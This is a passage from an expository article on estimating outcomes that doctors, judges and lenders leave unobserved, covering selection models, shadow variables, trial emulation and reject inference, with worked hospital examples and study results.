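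Methods for judging advisors have the same limit. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates how well a model will perform in a new hospital when the old one recorded outcomes for only some patients. This requires assuming that the unrecorded outcomes are missing at random (MAR), which the paper notes can't be tested directly with observable data.

So the hospital needs information from outside the incomplete records. It might compare doctors who see similar patients, look for a clinical trial that has answered the same question, or find an outcome that was recorded for untested patients too.

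### Comparing doctors who see similar patients

Suppose half of the 1,000 chest-pain patients happen to see doctors who test 60% of their patients, and the other half see doctors who test 20%.

| | High-testing doctors | Low-testing doctors | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Tests | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Positive results | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Positives per test | 25% | 45% | 15% of the extra tests |

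If both groups of doctors tested at random, they would find disease at about the same rate. The gap between 25% and 45% is too large to be chance, so testing was selective. All the doctors would probably test the 100 most worrying patients, of whom 45% are sick. The high-testing doctors probably also test another 200, of whom 15% are sick, while the low-testing doctors send those patients home.

So far this only rejects MCAR again. To reject MAR, the hospital has to compare patients whose records look the same. Suppose each group of doctors sees 150 patients with an abnormal ECG. The high-testing doctors test all 150 and find 54 cases (36%), while the low-testing doctors test 90 and find 42 (47%). The extra 60 tests find only 12 more cases (20%), which suggests that something outside the record guided the low-testing doctors. But the margin of error on the gap between the two rates is about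 13 percentage points, so the gap could still be due to chance. With four times as many patients and the same percentages, the margin would be about 6 points and the hospital could reject MAR.

All of this assumes that patients reach doctors as if at random. The doctor's testing habits then serve as an exclusion variable: they affect whether a result exists but not whether the patient is sick. The assumption fails if a triage nurse sends the worst cases to particular doctors, or if the low-testing doctors mostly work nights, when sicker people come in. A hospital can check whether high-testing and low-testing doctors see patients with similar ages, symptoms and histories, but not whether those patients differ in ways nobody recorded, such as how grey they looked.

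Interpreting the 15% as the disease rate in an actual group of patients requires a second assumption, monotonicity, which is that a high-testing doctor would test everyone a low-testing doctor would test. This fails when doctors differ in skill as well as in caution. Suppose the high-testing doctors pick 300 of their 500 patients more or less at random, while the low-testing doctors are good at spotting heart disease. If 25% of all patients were sick, the two groups could produce exactly the figures in the table, and under its 20% rule the hospital should test everyone. Under monotonicity, a more natural guess is that the 200 patients whom even high-testing doctors don't test are no sicker than the 15% group. The overall rate would then be between 15% and 21%, which makes it hard to decide whether to test everyone.

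If we assume neither monotonicity nor anything else about those 200, the overall rate could be anywhere from 15% to 55%. That is narrower than the hospital's original range of 12% to 72%, but it still doesn't settle the decision. The 30% rate among tested patients is now harder to believe as an overall rate, because 75 of the 200 (37.5%) would have to be sick for it to hold.

### Judges and emergency doctors

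Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to test whether an algorithm could improve bail decisions in New York. Records show new crimes before trial only for released defendants, but some judges release more people than others, and cases are assigned to them more or less at random. The researchers therefore started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose more of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare the resulting crime rate with that of the stricter judges without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

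Their best-known figures come from a policy simulation, in which the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The second figure depends on stronger assumptions than the comparison of judges does, because it involves releasing people whom judges had jailed, possibly for unrecorded reasons.

The same variation between judges can show whether unseen cases differ by group. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this variation to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct among all white and all Black defendants in New York City, including those in jail. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of release decisions. Data on released defendants alone couldn't have shown this, because judges may have chosen differently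 within each group. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges also make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) found that doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack had useful private information but also made mistakes. The study covered 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients went on to have a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers trained a model to predict who would need such treatment if tested.

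In the data that the researchers had held back, the model predicted 2,738 positive tests among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. Doctors had found only 266 positives in the same data. It's implausible that they missed ten times as many cases as they found, so the untested patients were probably healthier than their records suggested.

The team could identify some of the information that doctors had and its main model lacked. That model didn't use ECGs, because many patients had none. For patients who had one, adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk in 97.5% of cases, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. A decision-support tool without ECGs would have recommended testing many people whom doctors had sensibly sent home.

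Yet doctors had also sent home people in danger. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of a major cardiac event in the next 30 days is about 2%. In the untested group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had such an event. That group was only 0.15% of untested patients, but the next riskiest group, five times as large, had a rate of 6.8%. Some of these patients may have been too frail for treatment, and doctors may have known it. So the researchers looked separately at high-risk untested patients who hadn't even had an ECG, which doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble. Their event rate was still 4.3%.

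For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived on different shifts. For each patient, they measured the shift's tendency to test by the share of its other patients who were tested, and adjusted for hour, day and season. Patients looked similar across shifts on age, sex, income and most other recorded characteristics. On average, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. But among patients in the top fifth of predicted risk, it lowered the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

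The effect on deaths is surprisingly large. On a Monday evening, the highest-risk patients had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. If those 3 extra tests per 100 patients explained the whole difference in deaths, most of them would have saved a life. The paper also gives a much larger estimate of how much testing varies between shifts, which would make the result more believable. But the triage team could also have affected care in ways other than testing. The researchers reply that such effects should also appear in low-risk patients, where they find none. This weakens the objection, but a more alert team might make the most difference to the sickest patients.

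At a given predicted risk, high-testing shifts did not have a noticeably different share of positive tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the shifts saw similar patients, but the patients could have differed without changing the share. Selective testing lowers the share of positives among doctors who test more, as in the chest-pain example, and sicker patients on high-testing shifts could have offset that drop. The estimate was also imprecise.

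Comparing shifts also provides no information about patients whom no team would test. The method requires a record of who made each decision, or at least when. The researchers repeated other parts of the study on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, but couldn't repeat the comparison of shifts because insurance claims don't include arrival times.

### Comparing with a known answer

When an advisor recommends treatments, the unseen outcome is what would have happened to the same patient on the other treatment. Doctors' private information can mislead here too, because if they give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, the drug will seem linked to death. Researchers call this confounding by indication. A randomised trial avoids it because chance decides who gets the drug, so one way to test an advisor's records and methods is to use them on a question that a trial has already answered.

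Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, used UK general-practice records linked to hospital admissions and deaths to study two drugs for heart failure in which the heart pumps out too little blood. Trials show that beta-blockers help these patients live longer, and that digoxin makes no difference to deaths. The researchers wrote rules for an imaginary trial and applied them to the records, an approach called target trial emulation. For each drug, they compared eligible patients who started it with those who didn't, every month for five years. The digoxin comparison had 1,678,203 entries but probably fewer people, since one person could enter in several months.

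They then adjusted for differences between the groups in four ways. Matching pairs each patient who started the drug with a similar one who didn't. Weighting gives more influence to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone with their record. Targeted maximum likelihood uses one model of the prescribing and another of the deaths, and works if either is right. These three methods used 39 characteristics the researchers had selected. The fourth used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to process each patient's whole recorded history up to that point.

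The table gives the two-year risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it, so a figure below 1 means fewer deaths. The last column is for a simulation in which the true ratio was 0.61.

| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trials | 0.69 | 0.99 | – |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| Matching | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| Weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 | 0.61 |
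| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| Transformer | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0.64 |

All four methods came close to the truth in the simulation, but on the real records every one of them made beta-blockers look useless or harmful and digoxin look harmful. An advisor that relied on any of them would steer patients away from beta-blockers, which save lives.

The simulation kept the real patients' characteristics but generated their prescriptions and deaths by formula, with five recorded illnesses influencing both. It showed that the methods work on such data when the record contains everything that matters. When the researchers left thyroid disease and chronic lung disease out of the weighting method, its estimate rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The Transformer's estimate didn't change, because both illnesses were still in the histories it processed. The Transformer can therefore compensate when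 an analyst forgets to list a recorded factor, but not when nobody recorded the factor.

Shishir Rao, one of the supervising authors, thinks the contrast proves that unrecorded facts caused the failure. In the University of Oxford's summary of the study, he calls the failure a data problem and says "you cannot compute your way to information that was never recorded". This is the most likely explanation, because a standard grade of how badly heart failure limits a patient was missing for more than 95% of patients, and doctors would surely consider that when prescribing.

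But the real records also differed from the simulation in other ways. Actual prescribing depends on far more than five illnesses. Heart rate was missing for more than half of the entries, and the method used to fill such gaps normally assumes MAR. The diagnostic codes that identified this kind of heart failure capture only about 10% of people with heart failure, and those people may not resemble the patients in the trials. The comparison group also included people whose doctors may already have decided against the drug. In the beta-blocker comparison, 34.4% of people who didn't start the drug had asthma, a traditional reason for caution with beta-blockers, compared with 23.6% of those who did. The study doesn't separate these causes. Separating them would require adding the missing severity grades for some patients and checking whether the estimates moved towards the trial result.

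Other emulations have done better. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 comparisons between an emulation and its trial. In 79% of them, the two results differed by no more than chance could explain, and this rose to 87% for the 62 emulations that followed the trial's design more closely. The emulated effect was on average 0.97 times the trial's, but this average combines errors in opposite directions. The ratio was 0.76 for blood clots in the veins and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes.

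These rates may overstate how well emulations match trials. By the 79% measure, an imprecise study agrees with nearly any trial result, and researchers who already know the trial's result may be less keen to publish an emulation that doesn't match it. Fan and colleagues point out that few teams publish an emulation before the trial's results are out. One team did so in a prominent case, on invasive treatment for older people with heart attacks, and the trial's result later differed from theirs.

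The heart-failure study also made a difficult comparison, between people who started a drug and people who didn't. Private information usually matters less when a study compares two drugs that doctors prescribe at the same stage of an illness. A hospital that wants to check an advisor this way should therefore choose trials of decisions much like the ones the advisor will inform. Failing such a check is strong evidence of a problem, but passing it for one drug is only weak evidence that the advisor will be reliable for another drug that doctors prescribe for different reasons.

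### Accuracy among patients without a label

A developer who reports that an advisor is 90% accurate has usually measured this on cases with known outcomes. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias and have studied it since at least 1983, when Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed what happens if only some patients get the definitive test.

In the chest-pain example, an advisor that flags everyone with an abnormal ECG would flag 96 of the 120 sick patients (80%) among the 400 tested, and clear 136 of the 280 healthy ones (49%). If we include the other 600 patients and assume that results are MAR given the ECG, it would flag 120 of 225 sick patients (53%) and clear 595 of 775 healthy ones (77%). The advisor seemed to miss only a fifth of sick patients, rather than nearly half, because doctors seldom tested people with a normal ECG, and those are the only people in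 whom it can miss a case.

The correction is only as accurate as the MAR assumption. If the disease is a third as common in untested patients as in tested ones with the same ECG, the advisor flags 104 of 155 sick patients, or 67%. The hospital can't tell from its records whether the right figure is 53% or 67%, but 80% is wrong either way. Schubert and colleagues cite 2023 work by Conor Corbin and colleagues showing that machine-learning models have the same problem when developers evaluate them only on labelled patients.

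A more direct check uses an outcome that can be observed in every patient, tested or not, such as death. Schubert and colleagues did this and found that models trained on catheterised patients ranked untested patients worse than chance. The result didn't depend much on which events they counted. When they counted only deaths, the three models' AUCs among untested patients were 0.387 to 0.442.

The models trained at another hospital, in China, where every patient had had the invasive test, gave very different results depending on the type of heart trouble they predicted. One predicted heart attacks from a fully blocked artery, which often show on an ECG. Among the untested American patients, 2.7% of those in the lowest tenth of its scores had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 30.5% in the highest tenth. Another model predicted unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart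 that can leave the ECG normal. It ranked the American patients in reverse, with events in 34.3% of the lowest tenth and 5.7% of the highest. On new patients from its own hospital, the angina model had an AUC of 0.618, which would have suggested that it was weak but not dangerous.

Selective testing is probably not the whole reason for the angina model's reversal. Its AUC for cardiac events was also below 0.5 (0.402) among the American patients who had the invasive test. Many of the Chinese patients without unstable angina were having a full heart attack, so the model may have learned to lower its angina score when an ECG looked alarming. It would then give lower scores to patients at higher risk of cardiac events, even if doctors had tested everyone. The simulation by Schubert and colleagues gives cleaner evidence about selection. In it, the ranking reversed only when both conditions held: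 doctors tested selectively, and much of the disease did not show on the ECG.

The simulation also suggests a remedy for when a hospital can't find out why its doctors ordered tests. Training the model to predict only the disease that shows on an ECG raised its AUC among untested patients from 0.378 to 0.638, which matched the result of reweighting by the true chances of being tested. However, this method requires labeling the types of disease separately, and the model's predicted risks are too low because they leave out disease that doesn't show on an ECG.

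Even a patient's death is sometimes no use as a check on whether they could have recovered. Many patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors and families may withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely. If the patient then dies, nobody learns whether they would have woken up. A model that counts these deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict the decision to withdraw life support.

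*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), the outcome could not be observed because of a decision to limit treatment or another fatal complication. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well gave substantially different chances of recovery for these 1,429. A hospital that chose between the models on the usual accuracy figures would therefore ignore a difference that affects more than half of such patients.

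Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on patients with known outcomes. That doesn't show which model is better. The experts never saw the outcomes either, and if they share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment, a model that agrees with them will repeat it.

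## Estimating unseen outcomes with selection models

Even if comparing doctors shows a hospital that its untested patients differ from its tested ones, the hospital still needs to estimate how many untested patients are sick. A weighted average is enough if the record explains the doctors' choices. Otherwise, the usual tool is a selection model, which describes the outcome and the decision to observe it together. Selection models can correct for unrecorded information that doctors used, but only under assumptions that the hospital's records can't confirm.

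### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

In one version of the chest-pain example, doctors choose whom to test by the ECG alone. They test 240 of the 300 patients with an abnormal ECG and find 96 cases, and they test 160 of the 700 patients with a normal ECG and find 24 cases.

Inverse-probability weighting gives each tested patient a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a patient with the same record gets tested. Patients with an abnormal ECG have an 80% chance of being tested, so each one tested counts as 1.25 patients. Patients with a normal ECG have about a 23% chance, so each one tested counts as 4.375. The weighted number of cases is 96 × 1.25 + 24 × 4.375 = 225, or 22.5% of all 1,000 patients. Predicting the outcome from the disease rate in each ECG group, as before, gives the same answer.

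With dozens of variables in the record, either the model of testing or the model of disease could be wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i - m(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $m(X)$ is the predicted chance of disease and $\pi(X)$ is the estimated chance of a test. The estimator starts from the average prediction, then corrects it using the weighted prediction errors among tested patients. Suppose the disease model wrongly predicts a 30% chance for everyone, or 300 cases in total. Among tested patients with an abnormal ECG, it predicts 24 too few cases, so the correction adds 24 × 1.25 = 30. Among tested patients with a normal ECG, it predicts 24 too many, so the correction subtracts 24 × 4.375 = 105. The total is 225 again. If the disease model is right and the testing model is wrong, the prediction errors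 average zero within each ECG group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

None of these three methods corrects the estimate if results are missing not at random (MNAR). In the version where doctors also go by how patients look, the true number of cases is 155, but all three methods still give 225. The correct weights for sick patients would be 1.08 with an abnormal ECG and 2.125 with a normal one, but to calculate them the hospital would have to know how many sick patients went untested. Double robustness protects against an error in only one of the two models, and here both are missing this information.

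Ulichney and Coston simulated data in which an unrecorded variable influenced both the outcome and whether anyone recorded it. Their doubly robust estimator was among the best when that influence was mild or moderate, but every estimator they compared became more biased as the influence grew stronger.

Weighting also works poorly when some kinds of case are almost never observed. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examined 9,780 loan applications to a German bank, which had accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. The largest weight was 307, so one accepted applicant stood in for 307 people. After weighting, the 4,000 accepted applicants provided about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Dropping the new customers would make the weights less extreme, but it would exclude the people the bank most needs to learn about.

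### Heckman's model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published the best-known correction for private information. It is easiest to follow when the outcome is a number, so suppose the heart test gives a severity score. The model has two equations:

$$Y = x\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{doctors test if } z\gamma + u > 0.$$

The outcome equation predicts the score from recorded features $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that those features don't predict. The observation equation predicts testing from recorded features $z$, and $u$ is everything else that makes doctors more or less likely to test. Heckman assumed that $\varepsilon$ and $u$ follow a joint normal distribution, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and 1 and correlation $\rho$. If sweating patients tend to have high scores and doctors tend to test them, $\rho$ is positive. If $\rho = 0$, results are missing at random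 (MAR).

The average score among tested patients follows in three steps.

1. Doctors test only when $u > -z\gamma$, so the average score among the tested is $x\beta + E[\varepsilon \mid u > -z\gamma]$.
2. Under joint normality, $\varepsilon$ equals $\rho\sigma u$ plus a part that has nothing to do with $u$. The average of $\varepsilon$ among the tested is therefore $\rho\sigma$ times the average of $u$ among them.
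3. The average of a standard normal variable above the cutoff $-z\gamma$ is $\lambda(z\gamma) = \phi(z\gamma)/\Phi(z\gamma)$, where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the chance of a test.

This gives

$$E[Y \mid x, z, \text{observed}] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\lambda(z\gamma).$$

The function $\lambda$, known as the inverse Mills ratio, measures how unusual the tested patients' unrecorded reasons for testing are. It is large when doctors test few patients with a given record, because those they do test must have had strong unrecorded reasons, and close to zero when doctors test nearly all such patients.

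With a standard deviation of 10 and $\rho = 0.5$, the product $\rho\sigma$ is 5. If doctors test 40% of patients, $\lambda$ is 0.97 and the average score among the tested is 4.8 points too high. If they test 90%, $\lambda$ is 0.195 and the error is about 1.0 point. In the 40% case, untested patients score on average 3.2 points below the true average, so the gap between tested and untested patients is about 8 points.

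Heckman's two-step method, as *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) describes it, first fits the observation equation to all the patients and calculates $\lambda$ for each one. It then regresses the observed scores on $x$ and $\lambda$. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$, and $x\beta$ without the $\lambda$ term predicts the average score for all patients with record $x$, tested or not. An ordinary regression on the tested patients gives the wrong answer because it leaves out $\lambda$. Models of which studies get published use the same idea.

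For a yes-or-no outcome such as disease, one can't simply add $\lambda$ to the usual regression. The standard version, called a bivariate probit, supposes that a patient has the disease if $x\beta + \varepsilon > 0$, with the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ fixed at 1. Then

$$P(\text{tested and positive} \mid x,z) = \Phi_2(x\beta,\, z\gamma;\, \rho),$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the chance that two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ fall below $x\beta$ and $z\gamma$. The model chooses $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ to fit the numbers of untested, positive and negative patients, and $\Phi(x\beta)$ is the disease rate among everyone with record $x$. Yes-or-no outcomes carry less information than scores, because a positive result doesn't show how far past the threshold a patient is.

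### What identifies the answer

In the earlier example, two groups of doctors see similar patients and test 20% and 60% of them, so $\lambda$ is 1.40 for the low-testing group and 0.64 for the high-testing group. The exclusion variable is the group a patient happens to see. Suppose the average severity score among tested patients is 57.0 for the low-testing doctors and 53.2 for the high-testing ones. These two averages are enough to solve for the model's two unknowns, $\rho\sigma$ and the true average. Dividing the 3.8-point difference in scores by the 0.76 difference in $\lambda$ gives a $\rho\sigma$ of about 5, and subtracting 5 × 1.40 from 57.0 gives a true average of 50.

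*Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) points out that the standard exclusion condition isn't enough to determine a single answer. Its model also requires that the relation between the outcome and selection not vary with the exclusion variable. In the hospital, this means the two groups of doctors must make equally good use of what they see. If the low-testing doctors are better at spotting illness, their $\rho$ is higher and the calculation above is wrong.

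Without an exclusion variable, $x$ and $z$ contain the same features, and the model can separate $\lambda$ from $x\beta$ only because $\lambda$ is curved. But $\lambda$ is only slightly curved. As the chance of a test rises from 30% to 70%, $\lambda$ falls from 1.16 to 0.50. At 50% it is 0.80, while a straight line between the two ends would give 0.83. Multiplied by a $\rho\sigma$ of 5, that difference is 0.15 points, in a score with a standard deviation of 10 between patients. Detecting it would take tens of thousands of tested patients, and a slight real curve in the relationship between severity and age could produce the same difference. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's model can have a unique solution without an exclusion variable and still give poor estimates.

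The assumed shape can matter a great deal even with an exclusion variable. In the same two groups, the low-testing doctors find the disease in 9% of all their patients, and the high-testing doctors find it in 15%. To estimate the share it would find if doctors tested everyone, the hospital has to extend a curve through three known points: 0% found when nobody gets a test, 9% when 20% do and 15% when 60% do.

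One simple choice is the quadratic through those points, $0.55t - 0.5t^2$, where $t$ is the share of patients tested. At $t = 1$ it gives 5%, which is impossible because the high-testing doctors have already found the disease in 15% of their patients. The curve also peaks when doctors test 55% of patients and then falls, but testing more patients can't reduce the share found to have the disease.

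| Assumed shape beyond 60% tested | Overall disease rate | Decision under the 20% rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 5% | Don't test everyone |
| Bivariate probit | 16% | Don't test everyone |
| Straight line at the last observed slope | 21% | Test everyone |

All three curves fit the known points exactly. The quadratic is easy to reject, but the data give no reason to prefer 16% to 21%. The bivariate probit gives 16%, with a $\rho$ of about 0.64, because the normal distribution implies that the share of patients who are sick falls quickly among those doctors are least inclined to test. That could be true, but it could be wrong for patients with few outward symptoms, whom even cautious doctors send home.

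Many later models replace the normal distribution with something more flexible. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) responds to criticism that Heckman's model isn't robust when its assumptions fail, and *Selection-t Models* allows more extreme values than a normal distribution does. Other models need no exclusion variable but rely on other assumptions instead. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) assumes no error distribution but restricts the form of the selection equation. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) covers counts that must pass several selection rules, and its proof still assumes jointly normal errors. A developer who says that an advisor's model "needs no exclusion variable" should be able to name the assumption that replaces it.

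### Shadow variables

A shadow variable predicts what the result is, whereas an exclusion variable predicts whether there is one. Once the result and the other recorded features are known, a shadow variable is unrelated to whether the result is missing. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, give the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Researchers wanted teachers' assessments, but some teachers didn't respond, while parents' reports were available for every child. A parent's report is related to the teacher's assessment, but probably has no influence of its own on whether the teacher fills in the form.

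Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose parents report problems in 300 of 1,000 children.

| | Teacher reports a problem | Teacher reports no problem | No teacher response | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent reports a problem | 75 | 120 | 105 | 300 |
| Parent reports no problem | 35 | 504 | 161 | 700 |

Among children with a teacher's response, 110 of 734 (15%) have a problem. Let each observed problem stand for $a$ children and each observed non-problem for $b$. If response depends only on the teacher's own assessment, the same $a$ and $b$ apply in both rows:

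$$75a + 120b = 300, \qquad 35a + 504b = 700.$$

The solution is $a = 2$ and $b = 1.25$, so teachers responded for half the children with problems and 80% of the others. The true rate of problems is 22%. Assuming that responses were missing at random given the parent's report would have produced an estimate of 16%.

This works because the outcome and the shadow variable each have two values, which gives as many equations as unknowns. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain that a yes-or-no shadow variable isn't enough for a continuous outcome, and that even a continuous shadow variable needs further conditions. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) sets out when a valid shadow variable determines the answer.

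Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen also developed doubly robust estimators for MNAR data. These combine a model of the observed outcomes with a model of response at one reference value of the outcome, and remain valid if either one is wrong, but not both. Double robustness doesn't protect against errors in a third model, which describes how the odds of a missing result change with the result itself and must be correct. In the MAR version, the third model is the assumption that these odds don't change.

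A shadow variable must also predict the outcome well. If parents' reports were barely related to teachers' assessments, the two equations would be nearly the same, and small chance differences would greatly change the estimate. Bücker simulated a shadow variable with a correlation of only 0.05 with the unexplained part of the outcome. Conventional 95% intervals for how strongly missingness depended on the outcome contained the true value in 90–92% of runs. A method designed for weak shadow variables achieved the intended 95% coverage, but with 8,000 cases its intervals were unbounded in 93% of runs, so they couldn't rule out arbitrarily strong dependence in at least one direction.

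Analysts can easily miss this problem, as they did with the German bank. In 2013 Bücker and others used the number of months at the applicant's current address as a shadow variable, because it had almost no relation to whether the bank accepted an application. The new paper reproduces that analysis and finds that months at the address had almost no relation to default either. The test statistic was 0.33, far below the paper's standard of 10 for a useful variable. The earlier estimate implied that a good borrower's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad borrower with the same characteristics. In the reanalysis, the data were compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000, and Bücker warns that even this range may not have its nominal 95% coverage.

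None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked as a shadow variable, and neither would any of the six in a second data set, of 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club. Bücker proves that this must happen when a lender builds the best scorecard it can from certain characteristics and accepts people by their score. The best scorecard ignores only characteristics that don't improve its predictions, so any characteristic that does improve them affects acceptance and can't be a shadow variable.

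The proof leaves some cases to check. Perhaps both very short and very long employment predict default, but the scorecard can only add or subtract points in proportion to its length. The analyst may also care about a different outcome from the lender's, or the lender may have built its scorecard on a different population. In a hospital, a more promising candidate would be information that is collected from every patient but that doctors never see when they order tests.

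### Domain constraints

Outside knowledge can sometimes replace a special variable. If the hospital learned from a reliable survey that 16% of such patients have heart disease, it could conclude that 160 of its 1,000 patients are sick. Since doctors found 120, the other 600 patients must include 40 cases, a rate of 6.7%. The hospital could calculate that total without assuming anything about the doctors, but it would still need a model to tell which of the 600 are most at risk.

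Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, built such a model. Each patient's risk depends on recorded features and one unrecorded quantity, and the chance of a test depends on that risk and on other influences such as screening policy. Heckman's model is a special case. The researchers add a prevalence constraint, which fixes the overall disease rate, and an expertise constraint, which lets certain features affect testing only through the patient's risk. For example, height might affect whether a doctor orders a cancer test only through its effect on cancer risk. The expertise constraint resembles the shadow-variable assumption, but it holds the patient's risk fixed instead of the eventual result.

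The model was applied to data from 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. About half had a mammogram in the next ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts what is known about the disease. This error arose because British screening starts at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram often have a particular reason for it. Fixing the overall cancer rate at 2% kept the model from assigning similarly high risk to untested younger women, and the estimated risk then rose with age.

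The researchers also had some evidence about the untested women. Among those who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the women in the top fifth of estimated risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% in the bottom fifth. The women to whom the model assigned the most unrecorded risk were also about twice as likely to have a family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had withheld from the model. These checks are encouraging, but the women who returned may not represent those who didn't. The 2% prevalence figure comes from reported cancer statistics, so it may leave out undiagnosed cancers. If it is wrong, it would distort the estimates for untested women as much as a correct figure would improve them.

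### Several filters in a row

Many outcomes are observed only after several decisions. A patient may have an examination, then a scan, then a biopsy, and each step changes which patients remain. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) gives a formula for how this filtering changes the average gap between outcomes and predictions. The formula splits the gap after filtering into three parts: error that existed before filtering, error from a change in the mix of predicted risks, and error from a change among cases with the same predicted risk. Private information produces the third part.

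In the chest-pain example with 155 cases, suppose an advisor correctly predicts a 34.7% risk for patients with an abnormal ECG and 7.3% for those with a normal one. Changing the mix of ECGs adds no error, because the predictions are correct for both groups. But doctors test the sicker patients within each group, so the disease rates among tested patients are 40% and 15%. Compared with these rates, the advisor seems to underestimate risk by an average of 6.3 percentage points. A developer who adjusted it to match the tested patients would introduce errors into its predictions.

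*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) jointly models a series of filters. At each stage, the clinician uses recorded features and unrecorded ones, such as slurred speech, to estimate the patient's risk of death. The patient moves to the next stage if that estimate exceeds a threshold. Later stages can add new information, and a patient at very high risk can skip a stage. The model estimates the risks and thresholds that best explain both the decisions and the recorded deaths.

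On simulated data, the model predicted the hidden outcomes better than simpler methods. Its AUC was 0.786, compared with 0.743 for the best alternative, and its average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.040, compared with 0.155. However, the researchers generated those data from the model's own assumptions.

They then used records of about 425,000 emergency visits at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The records showed whether patients died in hospital or intensive care, but not what happened to patients the emergency department sent home. The model estimated that the risk of death needed to enter intensive care was 5.1% for women and 4.5% for men. For an ordinary hospital bed, the thresholds were 0.43% for women and 0.32% for men.

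The raw figures for intensive care follow the same pattern. A smaller share of women than men went to intensive care (5.7% against 8.0%), and a slightly larger share of the women who went there died (13.1% against 12.4%). Sadhuka and colleagues caution that the differences are small and don't show that clinicians are biased. For example, women might arrive more often when intensive care is full, and the records don't show when it is full.

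The thresholds are also more convincing than the estimates for patients who went home. With real data, the researchers could only check predictions of intensive-care admission and of death among hospitalised patients, so their results don't measure the model's accuracy for patients whose outcomes are missing. Averaged over those two tasks, the model's AUC for women was 0.677, barely above the 0.674 of a simple model trained to predict intensive-care admission. The model's risk estimates were much better calibrated than those of the simple models, but the comparison scored each simple model on both tasks after it had been trained on only one.

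### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have tried for decades to solve the same problem through reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a continuing dispute in which some researchers attribute any benefit to chance and others report moderate gains. The dispute is hard to settle because most studies test their methods on accepted applicants rather than on the rejected applicants the methods are meant for.

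*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has better data, because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans it would normally have refused. In that random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally. The researchers trained scorecards on ordinary applications with various corrections for sampling bias, then tested them on the random sample. The last column shows the share of bad loans if a lender approved the 20–40% of applicants with the best scores.

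| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Treat every reject as a bad loan | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
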